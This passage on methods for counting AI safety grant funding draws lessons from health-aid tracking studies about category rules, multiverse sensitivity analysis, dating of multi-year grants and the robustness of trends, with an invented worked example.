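Countdown also had a narrower category, which left out reproductive health. For that category in 2013, IHME's published estimate was $2.3 billion higher than Countdown's, but IHME's rules produced a total 37 per cent lower than Countdown's when applied to the same records. Two codings of AI safety money could likewise agree on a total for interpretability while disagreeing about most of the grants in it, so a fair comparison requires running both sets of rules on the same list of grants.

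The disagreement was mostly about what to count. A project against malaria in pregnancy supports maternal health, and three of the methods count it there. IHME's categories can't overlap, so it has to assign the project to maternal health or to malaria, or divide it between them. Whether a method counted money for diseases such as malaria and HIV made far more difference than whether people or software read the records. (Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that they helped to produce the Countdown estimates, but they also criticise that method as slow and hard to replicate.) For AI safety, this suggests that an analyst will gain more from deciding what "interpretability" includes than from buying a better language model to apply a vague definition.

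Under the Muskoka method, core contributions to international agencies, a form of general support, made up 18 per cent of American aid for these purposes and 71 per cent of Finnish aid. Leaving them out would barely change a reader's view of American aid but would hide most of what Finland gave. A chart that counted only restricted grants would likewise make an AI safety funder that mainly gives general support look inactive.

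Two methods can produce similar totals for one year but different trends. Grollman, Arregoces and colleagues (2017), in *11 years of tracking aid to reproductive, maternal, newborn, and child health*, put aid for maternal, newborn and child health in 2013 within $0.4 billion of an IHME estimate of $9.7 billion. But they found that this aid had grown by 242 per cent since 2003, while IHME found 93 per cent. These figures imply 2003 totals of about $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion respectively.

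In *Estimates of aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn, and child health*, Dingle, Schäferhoff and colleagues (2020) applied the original Muskoka method and a later revision to the same 2017 data. They got $13.2 billion under the old rules and $15.9 billion under the new ones. The new rules added about $3.7 billion, mostly by including private donors and humanitarian aid and by counting more of the money from Gavi, an agency that pays for vaccines. They also removed about $1.0 billion, mostly for malaria. The paper lists the effect of each rule separately, which is more useful than publishing only the $2.7 billion difference because a reader who rejects one change can undo it.

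### Trying every combination

Changing one rule at a time shows what each rule does, but analysts make many choices at once. A full sensitivity analysis calculates the totals under every combination of defensible choices. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. For AI safety grants, the main choices are:

- which of the funder's focus areas to include
- which taxonomy to use
- whether a training grant counts towards the subject it teaches
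- how to divide general support
- whether to count a multi-year grant when the funder awards it or spread it over its term
- what to do with grants whose topic is unclear

Six choices with two options each give 64 combinations, and with three options each they give 729. A computer can calculate the totals for every combination in seconds once the dataset has a column for each option.

The table below shows how three coding choices change the totals in an invented example. A funder makes $4 million in ordinary interpretability grants in the first year and $6 million in the second. It also funds interpretability courses ($2 million, then $3 million) and gives general support to organisations where half the staff work on interpretability ($8 million, then $12 million). In the first year, it also makes a three-year, $18 million grant to a new interpretability lab.

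| Courses | General support | $18m grant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Leave out | Year of award | $22m | $6m | −73% |
| Count | Leave out | Year of award | $24m | $9m | −63% |
| Leave out | Divide by staff | Year of award | $26m | $12m | −54% |
| Count | Divide by staff | Year of award | $28m | $15m | −46% |
| Leave out | Leave out | Spread evenly | $10m | $12m | +20% |
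| Count | Leave out | Spread evenly | $12m | $15m | +25% |
| Leave out | Divide by staff | Spread evenly | $14m | $18m | +29% |
| Count | Divide by staff | Spread evenly | $16m | $21m | +31% |

Interpretability funding in the first year was between $10 million and $28 million, and it then either fell by up to 73 per cent or rose by up to 31 per cent. These ranges are more useful if the analyst explains that the direction of the change depends only on how one grant is dated. Spreading that grant over the years it covers shows how much money was available for work each year, and on that basis funding rose by 20 to 31 per cent.

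The analyst should separately report the range for each kind of result, such as totals and ranks, because some can be more robust than others. In the aid comparison, estimates of American aid for 2013 varied ninefold, from $0.6 billion to $5.4 billion, but the United States was the largest donor under every method.

The analyst should remove combinations that make no sense, such as counting both a donor's transfer to a regranting fund and the fund's own grants.

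A weakness of this method is that the analyst can influence the result by deciding which choices are "defensible". They can widen the range until nothing seems certain by adding an implausible rule, or narrow it by dropping an inconvenient one. It helps to write down the options and the reason for each before calculating any totals, and to publish the data so that others can add a rule. The proportion of combinations that show a rise also depends on which options are included, so it isn't a probability. Half of the rows in the table show a rise only because there are two options for dating the large grant.

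### Large grants and stable trends

Large grants dominate these ranges because of how the totals work. If a new rule changes the weights of some grants, the total for category k changes by:

change in T_k = Σ_i [(new w_ik − old w_ik) × a_i]

A grant's weight in a category can change by at most 1, so no grant can move a total by more than its own amount. One large grant can move a total far, but small grants can do so only if the rule shifts many of them in the same direction. The $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution in 2026 would be about 16 per cent of the total in a year with $1 billion in grants, so recoding it could change a category's share by 16 percentage points.

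A quick test of any trend is to leave out the largest grant and recalculate. If the analyst behind the October 2024 coding put the $14,459,002 record for deep-learning projects outside evaluations, dropping it lowers the 2022 total without evaluations to $47.6 million, and the fall to $10.8 million is still 77 per cent. The result is much weaker with evaluations included and the funder's figure of $50 million for 2024. In that case, dropping the record turns the fall into a slight rise unless evaluations received more than $2.4 million in 2022.

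A trend can also survive when the level is very uncertain. Suppose C is money that certainly belongs to an agenda, D is disputed money, and the rule counts a fraction f of the disputed money. From year 1 to year 2, funding grows by the ratio:

growth = (C2 + f × D2) / (C1 + f × D1)

As long as f is the same in both years, the total's growth ratio lies between C2/C1 and D2/D1. If the certain money grew by 20 per cent and the disputed money by 40 per cent, the total grew by 20 to 40 per cent whatever f is. In the invented example, the ordinary grants, the courses and the general support all grew by 50 per cent, so the trend can't be reversed by counting or leaving out the courses and general support. The $18 million grant can reverse it, because under one rule it goes from $18 million to nothing.

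Dingle and colleagues' lowest estimate of aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health in 2017 was $4.1 billion, counting only money in four categories entirely devoted to it. Their extreme upper limit, which includes all aid for health, water and humanitarian relief, was about $61 billion, roughly 15 times as much. The estimates grew at similar rates from 2016, by 9 per cent for the lowest, 10 per cent for the main estimate and about 11 per cent for the upper limit.

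The condition that f stays the same can easily fail. Pitt and colleagues found that Muskoka's rules gave totals 3 to 15 per cent lower than Countdown's, depending on the year, so the two usually show similar long-run growth. IHME's total varied from 24 to 56 per cent below the total for Countdown's narrower category. If that gap widened from 24 to 56 per cent while Countdown's total stayed level, IHME's total would fall by 42 per cent.

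If the rule counts a grant only when its text names the agenda, f for AI safety could fall abruptly in mid-2025, when Coefficient Giving's grant summaries stop. To keep f constant, an analyst can recode the earlier grants from their titles alone and compare those totals with the later ones. This makes the totals for every year before the change less accurate, but the trend more reliable.
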